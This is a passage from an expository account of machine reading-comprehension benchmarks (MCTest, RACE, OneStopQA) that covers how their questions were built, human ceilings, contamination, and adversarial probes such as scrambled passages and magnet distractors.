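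But the researchers had changed much else between the two sets. Writers for MC500 had to pass a grammar test. They no longer saw a sample story or a target school grade, and each got 15 random nouns to use if they wished, which was meant to make the stories more varied. The researchers had read every MC160 story and corrected two thirds of them. For MC500 they left most of the checking to other crowd workers and looked only at what those workers flagged. Any of these changes could have altered how often a question repeats its story's wording, and so could help explain why MC500 was harder for machines. It was probably not much harder to understand, since people's scores on the two sets, after corrections, did not differ significantly. A simple way to isolate the rule's effect would be to run its check on the MC160 questions and compare scores on those that pass and those that fail.

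The rule could only block cues that the researchers had thought of, and they suggested a more general defence. The software could run existing programs on each question as the writer worked and require a harder one if a program answered it too easily. New question sets would then get harder as programs improved. Researchers now use the term *adversarial filtering* for keeping or rewriting items according to whether a model gets them wrong.

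Test makers could also use questions that teachers had written for real school exams, like those collected in RACE. Liu and Lee (2020), in *Unsupervised Multiple Choices Question Answering*, tested their own version of the sliding window, which does worse than the original. It scored 42.8 percent on MC500 and 30.2 percent on RACE, where guessing gets 25 percent.

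## RACE and OneStopQA: school exam questions compared with a purpose-built test

Members of the public wrote MCTest's questions for a few dollars a story. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) instead took its questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. It contains 97,687 multiple-choice questions about 27,933 passages. Teachers had written them to test how well pupils understood English, and the researchers hoped that the same questions would work for machines.

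RACE became one of the most widely used reading tests for machines. In *STARC* (2020), Berzak, Malmaud and Levy compared it with OneStopQA, a much smaller test they had written. They gave samples of both tests to nearly 3,000 people and trained a language model to answer the questions with and without the passages. A far larger share of RACE's questions could be guessed without the passage, and a far larger share had several right answers or none.

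### Exam questions from three websites

Lai and colleagues thought MCTest too small for training a neural network. Other datasets were large enough, but their answer options came straight from the passage, so a program could often find the answer by searching. Crowd workers or software had written most of the questions, with so many mistakes that people scored only 82 percent on one test and 84 percent on another. Teachers write options in their own words, which lets them ask for the best title or the author's attitude, and schools set many exams.

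The researchers started with 519,878 questions from three free public websites. They removed duplicate passages and any question without exactly four options, that relied on a picture or table, or that contained the word "underlined" or "paragraph", since plain text loses that formatting. One website stored its answers as images, so the researchers ran two character-recognition programs and dropped every answer on which the programs disagreed. Fewer than one in five questions remained, about 28,000 from middle-school exams and 69,000 from harder high-school ones.

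One passage in RACE tells how Britain got its first postage stamp. At that time, the person who received a letter had to pay for it. A young woman named Alice looks at an envelope and hands it back to the mailman, saying she can't afford it. Sir Rowland Hill, standing nearby, pays for her, and she tells him there is nothing inside. Her fiancé promised to put signs on the envelope to show that he was well and had found work.

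One question asks why Alice gave the letter back. The correct answer is that she already knew its message. The teacher used Alice's excuse, that she had no money, as a distractor. A program that matches words would choose the excuse, and so would a pupil who stopped reading too soon.

A much weaker question on the same passage asks about the making of the first postage stamp. Its options are "in England", "in America", "by Alice" and "in 1910", which mix places, a person and a date. Anyone who knows a little about stamps can answer it without the passage. They can also answer a question about who thought of using stamps, since Hill is a historical figure.

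Lai and colleagues had crowd workers sort 500 of the questions by type. The workers judged that 59.2 percent needed some reasoning, compared with 20.5 percent in SQuAD, and that 15.8 percent needed only word matching, compared with 39.8 percent in SQuAD. MCTest's sliding window program got 32.2 percent of the questions right, two of the best neural networks of the time got 43.3 and 44.1 percent, and the crowd workers got 73.3 percent. Two years later, a new language model, RoBERTa, scored above 80 percent.

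### Planning the wrong answers

MCTest's rule governed which words a distractor contained. Berzak, Malmaud and Levy also fixed how each distractor in OneStopQA had to relate to the passage. They took 30 *Guardian* articles from a publisher's website for English learners, which has each article in its original form and in two versions simplified by professional editors. They wrote three questions for each of the 162 paragraphs, 486 in all, and made sure that every question worked with all three versions. They avoided questions that required arithmetic, speculation or much outside knowledge.

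One paragraph is about an international dispute over coca leaves, which indigenous people in Bolivia chew and which are the main ingredient of cocaine. Bolivia had obtained an exemption from a 1961 convention, "the framework that governs international drugs policy", and argued that the convention conflicted with its new constitution. A question asks what the convention was for. Its four options follow the scheme the researchers used throughout.

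- A is the key. It usually rewords information from one stretch of the paragraph, which the researchers call the *critical span*. Here A is that the convention regulated international policy on drugs.
- B is a plausible misreading of the critical span. Here it is that the convention was a discussion of whether indigenous Bolivians should be allowed to chew coca.
- C draws on another part of the paragraph, the *distractor span*. It may borrow words from there or state a fact that doesn't answer the question. Here it is that the convention discussed the legal status of Bolivia's constitution.
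- D is plausible but has no support in the paragraph. Here it is that the convention negotiated extradition agreements for drug traffickers.

The letters are labels for the researchers, and test-takers see the options in random order. Someone who picks B has found the right part of the text but misunderstood it. Someone who picks C has understood some of the text, and someone who picks D gives no sign of having understood any of it.

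The scheme also makes word matching less useful. In the coca question, the key shares "international", "policy" and "drugs" with the paragraph, but B shares "indigenous", "people", "chew" and "leaves", which all come soon after the name of the convention. The sliding window would therefore choose B. In tests by Berzak and his colleagues, the method scored 28.2 percent on OneStopQA, barely above chance, and 33.9 percent on RACE.

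Even when each option has a defined meaning, one can still look different from the rest, like the car engine among the kitchen goods. The researchers therefore preferred the four options to be worded either all alike or all differently. If only one stood out, it had to be A, B, C and D equally often across the test. They also discouraged writers from making B the opposite of A, and kept the options about the same length. The correct answer averages 7.2 words and the three distractors average 7.6, 8.1 and 6.9, so choosing the longest option doesn't help.

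### Trying the questions out

One person drafted the questions for each article, a second reviewed them, and the two settled their disagreements. The researchers then tried the questions on people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each participant first saw a question and its options and guessed the answer, then read the paragraph, and then answered the question again without the paragraph in view. Each article had 96 participants and each question had 32, half of whom read the original paragraph and half the simplest version.

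The researchers revised a question if its results crossed any of these thresholds:

| Result in the trial | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| More than 60% chose the key before reading | People can guess the answer |
| Fewer than 50% chose the key after reading | The question or its options are faulty |
| More than 95% chose the key after reading | The question is too easy |
| More than 30% chose the same distractor after reading | That distractor may be defensible |
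| The share choosing an option differed by more than 30 points between the two versions | The question may suit only one version |

The guessing threshold is lenient. When 32 people choose at random among four options, the share who pick the key averages 25 percent, with a standard error of about 8 points. A question that 45 percent guess correctly therefore probably contains a clue to its answer, and it would still have passed. The researchers may have had good reason not to set the limit lower, since each revision takes time and can introduce a new fault, but the leniency helps to explain why people and models can still guess some of OneStopQA's answers.

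After this trial, the researchers made final changes to even out the lengths of the options, then checked every marked span by hand.

### The same experiments on both tests

To compare the finished test with RACE, the researchers ran three experiments on Prolific with 648 items from each.

- In the answering experiment, people saw the passage, the question and the options, and chose an answer.
- In the guessing experiment, people saw only the question and options.
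- In the judging experiment, people saw everything and decided whether the question had one right answer, several or none.

Three people completed each item in each experiment. Each person began with two easy practice items, and the researchers excluded anyone who got either one wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer or guess. Because some crowd workers rush even when they are paid for accuracy, the researchers also brought 12 students into a laboratory, where each answered 36 items with the passages available.

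For the machine results, the researchers trained RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019, on RACE's training questions. For OneStopQA, they trained it further on 18 of the 30 articles and tested it on others, repeating this until they had tested it on every article. They retrained it whenever they withheld part of the input.

| Result (%) | RACE | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa with everything | 82.9 | 86.0 |
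| RoBERTa without the passage | 47.1 | 37.2 |
| RoBERTa with only the options | 40.0 | 34.7 |
| RoBERTa without the question | 60.8 | 68.8 |
| Crowd workers with the passage | 74.8 | 80.7 |
| Crowd workers without the passage | 39.3 | 31.9 |
| Items that all three judges said lacked a single right answer | 18.3 | 3.4 |
| Estimated human ceiling | 88.8 | 97.9 |
| Students in the laboratory | 84.7 | 95.3 |

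RoBERTa's scores with the passage are close, and on their own they would suggest that the two tests are about equally hard. Its no-passage scores are ten points apart. The all-or-nothing formula turns them into the share of items that the model could answer without reading:

RACE: *g* = (0.471 − 0.25)/0.75 ≈ 0.29

OneStopQA: *g* = (0.372 − 0.25)/0.75 ≈ 0.16

By this rough index, RoBERTa didn't need the passage for nearly three in ten RACE questions and about one in six OneStopQA questions. On RACE it beat chance by 58 percentage points with the passage and by 22 without it, so it had more than a third of that advantage without reading. On OneStopQA the share was a fifth.

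Part of the ten-point gap may come from training, however. RoBERTa trained on almost 88,000 RACE questions but only about 300 from OneStopQA at a time, so it had more opportunity to learn the habits of RACE's writers. The people in the guessing experiment had no such practice with either test, and they still scored about seven points higher on RACE (*g* = 0.19, compared with 0.09 on OneStopQA). Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the questions.

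The exams' original purpose may explain some of this. Pupils still learning English have to work out what the options mean before they can notice that one is more sensible than the others. Fluent adults notice at once, and RoBERTa had learned from a huge amount of English text, so questions that were hard enough for the pupils could be easy for both to guess.

People and RoBERTa both guessed correctly on only 18 percent of the RACE items and 12 percent of the OneStopQA items. These figures are almost identical to the overlap expected if their successes were unrelated, which is about 18.5 percent (0.471 × 0.393) on RACE and 12 percent (0.372 × 0.319) on OneStopQA. If both tests contained a fixed set of questions that anybody could guess, the overlap should have been larger.

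Trying questions out on people, as the makers of OneStopQA did, will miss many that a model can guess. The makers of ReClor, a set of questions from graduate admissions tests, therefore used models to find individual guessable questions. But testing on models would miss questions that people can guess. Without the paragraph, people chose D 27.5 percent of the time and B and C only about 20 percent each, probably because D often appeals to general knowledge. For example, an agreement about extraditing drug traffickers sounds like something an international convention would cover. RoBERTa was less biased towards D.

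### How high a careful reader can score

People can earn marks on a guessable question without reading the passage. When a question has two defensible answers, even people who have read the passage can lose marks. The researchers used the judging experiment to measure this second problem and estimate the human ceiling.

Their method assumes that a careful reader gets every sound question right and guesses among the defensible answers to a faulty one. A sound question therefore scores 1. A faulty question scores 1 divided by the average number of options the judges considered right, and a verdict that no option was right counts as four. For example, if two judges each accept two options and the third accepts none, the average is (2 + 2 + 4)/3, or 2.67, and the question scores 1/2.67, or 0.375. The ceiling is the average score over all the questions.

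For RACE this gives a ceiling of 88.8 percent. All three judges rejected 18.3 percent of its questions, and these questions lower the ceiling by 11.2 points, which means a reader can expect to get about 39 percent of them right. The problem is much worse in the high-school exams, where the judges rejected 22.5 percent of the questions and the ceiling is 86.4 percent, than in the middle-school exams, where they rejected 8.0 percent and the ceiling is 94.7 percent.

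Lai and colleagues had estimated the ceiling at 94.5 percent. They inspected a sample of questions, found 5.5 percent invalid and subtracted that from 100. This method counts every faulty question as a lost mark, although a reader would sometimes pick the official answer by luck. The later judges found 18.3 percent of questions faulty, over three times the earlier rate, which would put the ceiling at 81.7 percent by the same method. The two teams therefore disagreed about RACE more than their ceilings suggest.

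The two sets of judges may have been doing different tasks. The Prolific judges had to decide for themselves which options were right. Lai and colleagues do not say whether they knew the official answers when they judged the questions, and it is easier to justify an answer if you already know it is the official one. This could matter for questions about titles, for example. One RACE passage gives advice on eating sensibly at parties and exercising during the holidays, and a question asks for the best title. The official answer is presumably the one about avoiding weight gain over the holidays, but a reader could also defend "Do's and don'ts for keeping slim and fit".

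For *EMBRACE*, Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023) checked 3,424 of RACE's high-school test questions by hand and found only 200 with no fault of any kind. That figure overstates the problem, because even a missing space next to a comma counted as a fault, and 2,160 of the questions had faults only in the passage. The most common fault in the options was overlapping meaning, which affected 283 questions, or about 8 percent. This is more than Lai and colleagues' findings suggest, but well below the 22.5 percent that the Prolific judges rejected. The figures are not strictly comparable, however, because overlap is only one way for a question to lack a single right answer.

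Zyrianova and colleagues also noticed that the evidence for option A tends to come near the start of the passage and that for option D near the end. Exam writers often follow the order of the text, which helps pupils find their place. A model could learn this pattern and search only part of the passage for each option.

The Prolific estimate of the ceiling could be too high or too low. A question lowers the estimate only if all three judges reject it, so one that two judges rejected still counts as sound, which makes the estimate higher. But the judges were crowd workers, and crowd workers got a quarter of RACE's questions wrong with the passage in front of them. Some of the questions they rejected may have had one right answer that all three missed, which would make the estimate lower.

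The laboratory results are a partial check on the two ceilings. The students scored 84.7 percent on RACE and 95.3 on OneStopQA, a few points below each. Each score comes from only 216 answers, so the RACE score has a standard error of more than two points. Berzak and his colleagues concluded that careful people lose marks on RACE mainly because of faulty questions, and the scores are consistent with this. Faulty questions account for 11.2 of the 15.3 points the students lost on RACE and 2.1 of the 4.7 they lost on OneStopQA.

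A ceiling differs from the average score of ordinary readers, which depends heavily on the conditions. In *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements*, Shubi, Meiri and colleagues (2024) report how 360 native English speakers did on OneStopQA when they could not go back to the paragraph. The 180 who read each paragraph before seeing the question got 81.2 percent right, and the 180 who saw the question first got 86.9 percent. The laboratory students, who could look at the paragraph while answering, got 95.3 percent on the same test. A claim that a model reads better than people therefore means little unless it specifies which people and whether they could look back.

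### What RoBERTa needed from the paragraph

The researchers marked the critical and distractor spans in every paragraph of OneStopQA, so they could remove one span and leave the rest of the text. This is a finer test than removing the whole passage because it shows which part a model uses.

RoBERTa scored 86.0 percent with the whole paragraph and 87.3 with only the critical span. Removing only the distractor span also made almost no difference (87.2). When the researchers removed only the critical span, the score fell to 41.1, about four points above the score with no paragraph. The model's success thus depended almost entirely on the words the question writers intended it to depend on. Running this check on RACE would require first marking the relevant words in each passage.

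The same result shows that each question covers little text. A critical span averages 38 words, about a third of a paragraph, and half of the spans contain more than one sentence. A reader can answer most of the questions by understanding one or two sentences properly. In Sugawara and colleagues' terms, these questions mostly test the wording and the links between neighbouring statements, and seldom require a picture of the whole text. RACE's questions about main ideas and titles cover more of the text, but they are also more likely to have two defensible answers.

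The researchers found a weakness in their own test when they removed the question and kept the paragraph and options. RoBERTa still got 68.8 percent right, eight points better than on RACE. The researchers suggest this is probably because the correct answer in OneStopQA always follows from the paragraph, which is not true of RACE. A model can therefore ignore the question and look for the option that the paragraph supports. In the coca example, the paragraph says that the convention governs drugs policy but does not say that it governs extradition. This makes D easy to eliminate, and RoBERTa chose it only 2.4 percent of the time.

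C was supposed to prevent this. If every C were a true statement from elsewhere in the paragraph, a reader who hadn't seen the question could not tell it from A and would choose the two about equally often. RoBERTa chose C only 13.3 percent of the time, so it must usually have been able to tell them apart. The scheme allows C merely to borrow words from the distractor span, so C can be false. For example, one C is about the legal status of Bolivia's constitution, but the paragraph never says that the convention discussed it. Writers could fix much of this by requiring every C to be true, although they would then have to make sure that it could not pass as an answer.

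A high score without the question is a less serious weakness in a test than a high score without the passage, because choosing the option that agrees with the passage requires some understanding of both. But a system that ignores the question has not shown that it can find the information the question asks for.

The answer scheme also lets a tester distinguish kinds of mistakes. RoBERTa chose B 8.9 percent of the time, C 3.0 percent and D 2.1 percent. Crowd workers' wrong answers followed the same order, as did those of Shubi and colleagues' readers, who chose B 10.3 percent of the time, C 5.8 percent and D 2.7 percent when they had not seen the question in advance. Two readers can therefore have the same score even though one mostly misreads the right sentence and the other has lost track of the paragraph, a difference RACE would not reveal.

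The order doesn't prove that RoBERTa reads as people do, because B is close to the key in wording and subject and so will be the hardest option to reject for anything that compares the options with the critical span. Other researchers later investigated what models had learned from RACE by scrambling its passages and replacing its distractors.

### Scores above the ceiling

In 2020, RoBERTa scored six points below the estimated ceiling on RACE and 12 points below the ceiling on OneStopQA. Some combinations of models had already scored higher than RoBERTa on RACE, and Berzak and his colleagues warned that the test had little room left for meaningful progress.

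Developers still report RACE scores. RACE is the only reading comprehension test in the main results of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report from the chipmaker NVIDIA on one of its language models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also include it. The scores below are for base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The prompts contained no worked examples.

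| Base model | RACE (%) |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 93.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 93.21 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 92.15 |
| GLM-4.5 | 92.15 |
| Kimi K2 | 91.96 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 91.39 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 91.00 |
| Ling-flash 2.0 | 90.10 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 89.50 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 87.85 |

Nine of the ten models score above 88.8, the ceiling for RACE as a whole. The ceiling for high-school questions, 86.4, is probably the better comparison, because NVIDIA ran these tests with software from EleutherAI, a research group whose copy of the data, *race*, contains only the high-school test set. All ten models exceed that ceiling. The smallest lead, Lightning's 1.5 points, could be sampling error, because the ceiling comes from only 324 high-school questions. The largest, almost seven points, is too big to be sampling error.

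If 22.5 percent of the questions are faulty, a model that answers all the sound ones correctly scores 77.5 percent. To reach 93.3 percent, it must also choose the official answer on about 70 percent of the faulty questions, which adds the other 15.8 points. The ceiling is based on a careful reader getting about 40 percent of them. A model that makes mistakes on the sound questions would need to do even better on the faulty ones to reach the same score.

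One explanation is that the ceiling is too low. The judges may have rejected some difficult questions that had a single right answer, and a model that reads better than the judges would score points for answering them correctly. This is plausible for some of the questions, since crowd workers got only 70.3 percent right on the high-school part. The 12 students in the laboratory got 82.2 percent, which suggests that the judges were not far off, but the sample is small.

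A second possibility is that the model can tell which of two defensible answers a teacher would choose. People who have sat many exams learn to do this, and a base model may have learned it without training on RACE. Lai and colleagues kept fewer than a fifth of the questions they found on public websites, leaving out about 420,000. A model that learned from those would know a good deal about which title English teachers in China consider best for a passage, which is a different skill from understanding the passage.

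The model may also have seen the answers during training. RACE has been on the web since 2017, and its exams were there before that. Web pages make up almost half of the text in the first phase of training for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* and more than a third in the second, but this doesn't show that the training text included the exams or their answers.

Existing data could partly separate these explanations. The results of the *STARC* human experiments are public, so anyone can find the questions that all three judges rejected and see how often a current model chooses the official answer to them. If the model does so about 40 percent of the time, it is answering like the careful reader that the ceiling assumes. If it does so far more often, an expert could recheck whether the passage supports the official answer to each question. If the passage does not, the model must have got the answer from somewhere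 else.

A higher score on RACE no longer shows that one of these models reads better than another. Mistral Large 3 leads Kimi K2 by 1.3 points, but about one high-school question in five may have no single right answer, and the two models could differ only in how often they agree with the teachers on those questions. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored about one point higher than Nemotron 3 Super, though it has more than four times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The two may read almost equally well, or the larger one may read much better and the difference does not show up in its RACE score.

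OneStopQA leaves more room than RACE for scores to differ, because its ceiling is about 98 percent. But the test is small. Its 1,458 items are three versions of the same 486 questions, so a difference of a point or two between good models would mean little. The questions and answers have been on the web since 2020, so a high score from a current model could reflect contamination, as it could on RACE.

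## Scrambled passages and replaced distractors: what models of 2018 to 2021 had learned

Models' scores on RACE rose quickly after 2017, but the scores didn't show how a model chose its answers. A model such as BERT has 340 million parameters, far too many to inspect, so researchers altered the tests to see how the scores changed. Between 2018 and 2021 they deleted passages, scrambled them, added nonsense to them and replaced the distractors. The models are now out of date, but the experiments show how to investigate what produced a high score and how easy it is to conclude too much from a low one.

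### Tests without the question or the passage

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) measured how well programs did on five popular reading tests when either the question or the passage was useless. They paired each passage with a random question, or filled the passage with gibberish and scattered the candidate answers through it.

Some of the tests barely required reading the passage. The Children's Book Test gives a program 20 sentences from a story, then a 21st with one word missing and ten words to choose from. When the missing word was a preposition, one program scored 55.2 percent with the story and 56.9 percent without it, presumably because the sentence's grammar often settles which preposition fits. The story helped more with missing names, on which a stronger program scored 74.9 percent with it and 50.6 percent without it, still five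 times chance.

SQuAD came out best. A program scored 79.1 on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words, but only 14.8 without the right question and 4.0 without the right passage. Kaushik and Lipton judged SQuAD unusually well designed. However, removing the passage cannot reveal a program that matches words in the passage with words in the question. To look for such matching, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues replaced every word with a code made up of its part of speech and a number (*Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, 2019). "Saint Bernadette Soubirous" became noun 27, noun 28 and noun 29, and a word that occurred in both the passage and the question had the same code in each. BERT trained on these codes still scored 61.2 on SQuAD, although it had no information about what any word meant. It did much worse on multiple-choice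 tests, where the options often share few words with the passage.

Kaushik and Lipton recommended that researchers who publish a reading test, or a new system for one, also report scores with the question removed and with the passage removed. They worried that researchers had little reason to do so, because a paper may be easier to publish if it leaves out unflattering results.

### Training on scrambled passages

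Si and colleagues applied similar methods to five multiple-choice collections in 2019. Besides MCTest and RACE, they used DREAM, which has dialogues from English exams for Chinese learners, and MCScript and MCScript2.0, which have stories about everyday activities. They trained BERT on ordinary items, on items with the passage's words in random order, and on items with no passage. They then tested each version on ordinary items.

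| Collection | Chance (%) | Trained on ordinary items | Trained on scrambled passages | Trained without passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest (MC500) | 25.0 | 69.3 | 50.8 | 38.7 |
| RACE, middle school | 25.0 | 75.6 | 63.2 | 48.1 |
| RACE, high school | 25.0 | 64.7 | 56.6 | 51.5 |
| DREAM | 33.3 | 62.8 | 46.8 | 41.9 |
| MCScript | 50.0 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 76.8 |
| MCScript2.0 | 50.0 | 83.9 | 81.6 | 73.6 |

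On RACE's middle-school questions, BERT scored 27.5 points higher when trained with ordinary passages, and 15.1 points higher when trained with scrambled ones, than when trained with none. A scrambled version of the story about Nadia would still contain "boat", "plank" and "goats", but a reader could not tell who mended what. Si and colleagues reasoned that a person could learn nothing about answering questions from such items. They concluded that BERT had mainly learned which keywords go with correct answers, and that it did not need correct grammar.

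The last column is strong evidence of weak items. BERT answered more than half of RACE's high-school questions correctly after training without any passages. MCScript's high scores are weaker evidence, because its makers intended many of the questions to draw on common sense about everyday life that readers already have.

The conclusion about grammar is less certain. BERT had learned English from a large amount of ordinary text before Si and colleagues trained it, and the test passages were in their normal order. It could have used that order even after training on jumbled passages. The last column also isn't quite no-passage accuracy, since BERT still received the passages during the test.

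Sugawara and colleagues reversed the experiment by training BERT on ordinary items and scrambling the test. When they shuffled the words within each sentence, BERT kept an average of 78.5 percent of its score across ten tests. When they shuffled all the words in the passage, it lost an average of 21.3 percent of its score on the multiple-choice tests, and more on MCTest. This is more direct evidence that BERT could get most of its correct answers without word order. They note that a failure would have proved less, because another model might have answered correctly without word order.

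Models like BERT depend on word order when the task requires it. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) tested two multilingual relatives of BERT on filling in missing words. Fully scrambling the text reduced their accuracy by more than 90 percent. BERT's tolerance of scrambled passages therefore probably had more to do with the reading tests than with an inability to use word order.

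### Nonsense at the end of the passage

In their other experiments, Si and colleagues trained BERT normally and altered only the test. Their most damaging main method jumbled the words of the question and its distractors together and added them to the end of the passage. They jumbled the words again whenever a distractor remained intact, so the added text could not make a wrong answer correct.

In one MCScript passage, the narrator wakes to the sound of a newspaper landing on the driveway and sees that it is only 7:00. The question asks what time they woke up, and the options are "9:00 am" and "seven o'clock". The researchers added this to the passage:

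> time in they 00 the wake What am morning up: 9?

A person would skip the jumble and choose seven o'clock. But the correct option has the time in words and the passage has it in figures, while every part of the distractor, "9:00 am", now appears in the passage. A program that depends on the exact-match shortcut would choose the distractor.

The method isolates that shortcut better than removing the passage does, because it keeps all the original evidence. BERT's accuracy on RACE's middle-school questions fell from 75.6 to 41.0 percent, and across all the collections it lost an average of 49.5 percent of its score. The most informative fall was on MCScript, from 87.7 to 36.2 percent. MCScript questions have two options, so BERT would have scored about 50 percent if the nonsense had merely confused it and made it guess. Its score was well below that, so the added words must have attracted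 it to the wrong option.

Other results from the same study conflict with the claim that BERT could not detect word order. In one variant, the researchers replaced every distractor with the words of the key in random order, so a system that ignored order could only guess. BERT scored 49.1 percent on RACE's middle-school questions and 63.6 percent on MC500, about twice chance or more. On DREAM, adding the key to each distractor lowered BERT's accuracy from 62.8 to 47.9 percent, but when the researchers also scrambled the combined text, accuracy rose to 76.1 percent. BERT could evidently use word order to reject a garbled option, even if it often did not rely on word order when using a passage.

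Si and colleagues said that people could still answer the altered items but reported no test of this. Such a test matters because an attack is revealing only if it misleads models but not people. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022) defines adversarial examples in the same way.

### Options that attract a model whatever the question

Lin, Zou and Ding (2021), in *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension*, looked for options that models scored highly regardless of the passage and question. Their models were versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT trained on RACE. For each item, a model scored the four options separately, using the passage, the question and one option at a time without access to the other three. The option with the highest score was the model's answer.

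This made it easy to test extra options. Lin and colleagues scored 8,372 options from questions about other passages against each of 346 RACE questions, and counted how often each one scored higher than all four of a question's own options. Most did so at least occasionally, and options such as "all the above" did so on about 80 percent of the questions. The researchers called the strongest ones *magnet options*.

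They then replaced one distractor in each RACE question with a magnet. In a question about quantum computing, for example, they replaced the claim that computers could run by themselves with "misfortune may be an actual blessing". A good reader should find these questions slightly easier, because only three sensible options remain. But when the magnet was "A, B and C", the accuracy of the large version of RoBERTa fell from 84.6 to 29.7 percent. The model had probably learned from RACE's training questions that such options are often correct. Because it scored each option alone, it could not check what A, B and C were.

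Ordinary sentences used as distractors lowered accuracy less. "The passage doesn't tell us the end of the story of the movie" reduced the same model's accuracy only to 79.8 percent, though it reduced the accuracy of the smaller version of BERT from 61.4 to 38.1 percent. The dramatic figure therefore mostly reflects one kind of option and one way of scoring it.

The preferences came from training on RACE. The irrelevant options that the models favoured before that training had almost no relation to the ones they favoured afterwards. Lin and colleagues also removed most of the preference by adding a magnet to every training question as a fifth option. "A, B and C" had cut the smaller RoBERTa's accuracy from 73.8 to 16.6 percent, but after the new training the model scored 72.5 percent with that option present. Its accuracy on unaltered questions was 72.3 percent, slightly lower than before,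 so there is no sign that its reading had improved.

Twenty people answered 20 questions online, ten of which had been altered to include magnets. They got 94 percent of the altered questions right and 90 percent of the others. This shows that magnets don't greatly lower people's scores, but ten altered questions are too few to detect a small effect.

### AdvRACE and distractors from the passage

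Si, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, turned attacks of this kind into a standard test, AdvRACE. It consists of four altered copies of RACE's 4,934 test questions. One copy adds misleading sentences to the passages, another swaps neighbouring letters in important words, and two replace all three distractors. In one of those two, a language model writes the new distractors. In the other, which did the most harm on average, they come straight from the passage:

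1. The researchers insert the correct answers to RACE's training questions into their passages and train ALBERT to find them, given the question.
2. They give ALBERT the test questions without inserting the answers. The exact words of the key are not in the passage, so it picks out the phrases that look most like an answer.
3. From its top 20 phrases, they keep three that share few words with one another or with the key.

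In one passage, a boy named Everett asks a town councillor, Mr. Hanson, to turn a neglected area into a skateboard park. The question is what Everett was trying to persuade Mr. Hanson to do, and the correct answer is "provide money for a skateboard park". The teacher's distractors were about beautifying the neighbourhood, building an art centre and shrinking the parking lot. The replacement distractors are "build the ramps", "provide" and "repair the fence, it will be a great place for a skateboard park".

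RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 83.7 percent on the original questions to 48.8 percent on those with replaced distractors. Paid annotators got 95.9 percent right on a sample of 50. Si and colleagues attributed the models' losses to their reliance on matching text. This fits the earlier results, since every new distractor repeats words from the passage.

But a model that chooses one of these distractors may still have understood the passage. In one of the study's examples, a boy comes home crying with "zeroes" on his Chinese spelling test. The question asks why he was in tears, and the key is "he failed in the Chinese exam". The model chose the phrase about the zeroes, which is at least as good an answer. In another example, a father tells his child that having a job is a good way to save for things, and the question asks what the father advised. The key is "earn money to get what he wants",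 and the model's choice, "work", was counted as an error.

The annotators could mark a question as having several correct options, and they accepted 98 percent of the sample with extracted distractors. They also found nothing wrong with a sample of 50 original RACE questions and answered all of them correctly, although all three judges in the *STARC* experiments had rejected nearly one RACE question in five. Either they were exceptional readers or they were more forgiving of doubtful keys. The sample with extracted distractors is also small, so a score of 95.9 percent is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 86 to 99 percent. Even the bottom of that range is far above RoBERTa's score, so people did much better than RoBERTa on these questions, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

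### Why training on the attacks did not help much

Si and colleagues tried to fix this by adding altered items to the training data. They added items with extracted distractors, equal in number to a quarter of RACE's training set, and RoBERTa's accuracy on the attack rose from 48.8 to 89.4 percent. Because the model now scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, where it scored 80.0 percent, the researchers became suspicious and trained and tested RoBERTa on the options alone.

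| Distractors | Options-only accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Written by teachers (original RACE) | 39.8 |
| Extracted from the passage | 73.8 |
| Written by a language model | 83.7 |

With either kind of new distractor, RoBERTa could usually find the key without the passage or the question. This is probably because a teacher's answer is a tidy phrase, while the extracted distractors are often fragments, like "provide". A model that has seen thousands of these items can learn the difference and ignore the passage.

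The researchers found a similar shortcut in a model trained on passages with misleading sentences. They inserted a sentence that combined the question with its *correct* answer, which should make an item very easy. RoBERTa with ordinary training scored 95.8 percent, but the model trained on misleading sentences scored 19.7 percent, below chance. It had apparently learned to avoid any option that an inserted sentence supported.

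Altered items can therefore understate a model's ability if it has not trained on similar items, and overstate it if it has. Test makers who want to use a model's mistakes to choose better questions face a similar problem.

### Similar tests on newer models

Developers now seldom train a language model on thousands of items from a test before giving it that test, and the model usually sees all the options at once, so a magnet such as "A, B and C" should be much less effective. Newer models can also often make sense of scrambled text. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, scrambled the letters of every word in short news texts and asked multiple-choice questions about them. GPT-4 kept 87.8 percent of the advantage that the intact texts gave it over random letters. When asked to restore scrambled sentences, it removed about 95 percent of the differences from the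 originals. For a model like that, a good score on scrambled passages is no longer evidence that the questions don't require reading.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated experiments with missing and shuffled words on eight current models, mainly using sentence pairs in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. They removed every noun and measured how much of its lead over chance each model kept. On MNLI, an older test with known shortcuts, the seven models that answered without reasoning first kept 36 to 70 percent. On ANLI, whose writers had to invent items that fooled strong models, they kept 14 to 29 percent. The eighth model, which reasons before it answers, kept about the same share on both tests. A RoBERTa model trained on such pairs kept 72 percent on MNLI and 24 percent on ANLI.

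The models might have remembered MNLI, so the researchers tested them on 368 new items that none of them could have seen. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their lead on new items in MNLI's style than on new items without its usual cues. But the models got 93 to 98 percent of the items without those cues right when the items were intact. They could evidently make the inference without an obvious shortcut, and the older test could not distinguish that from using one.

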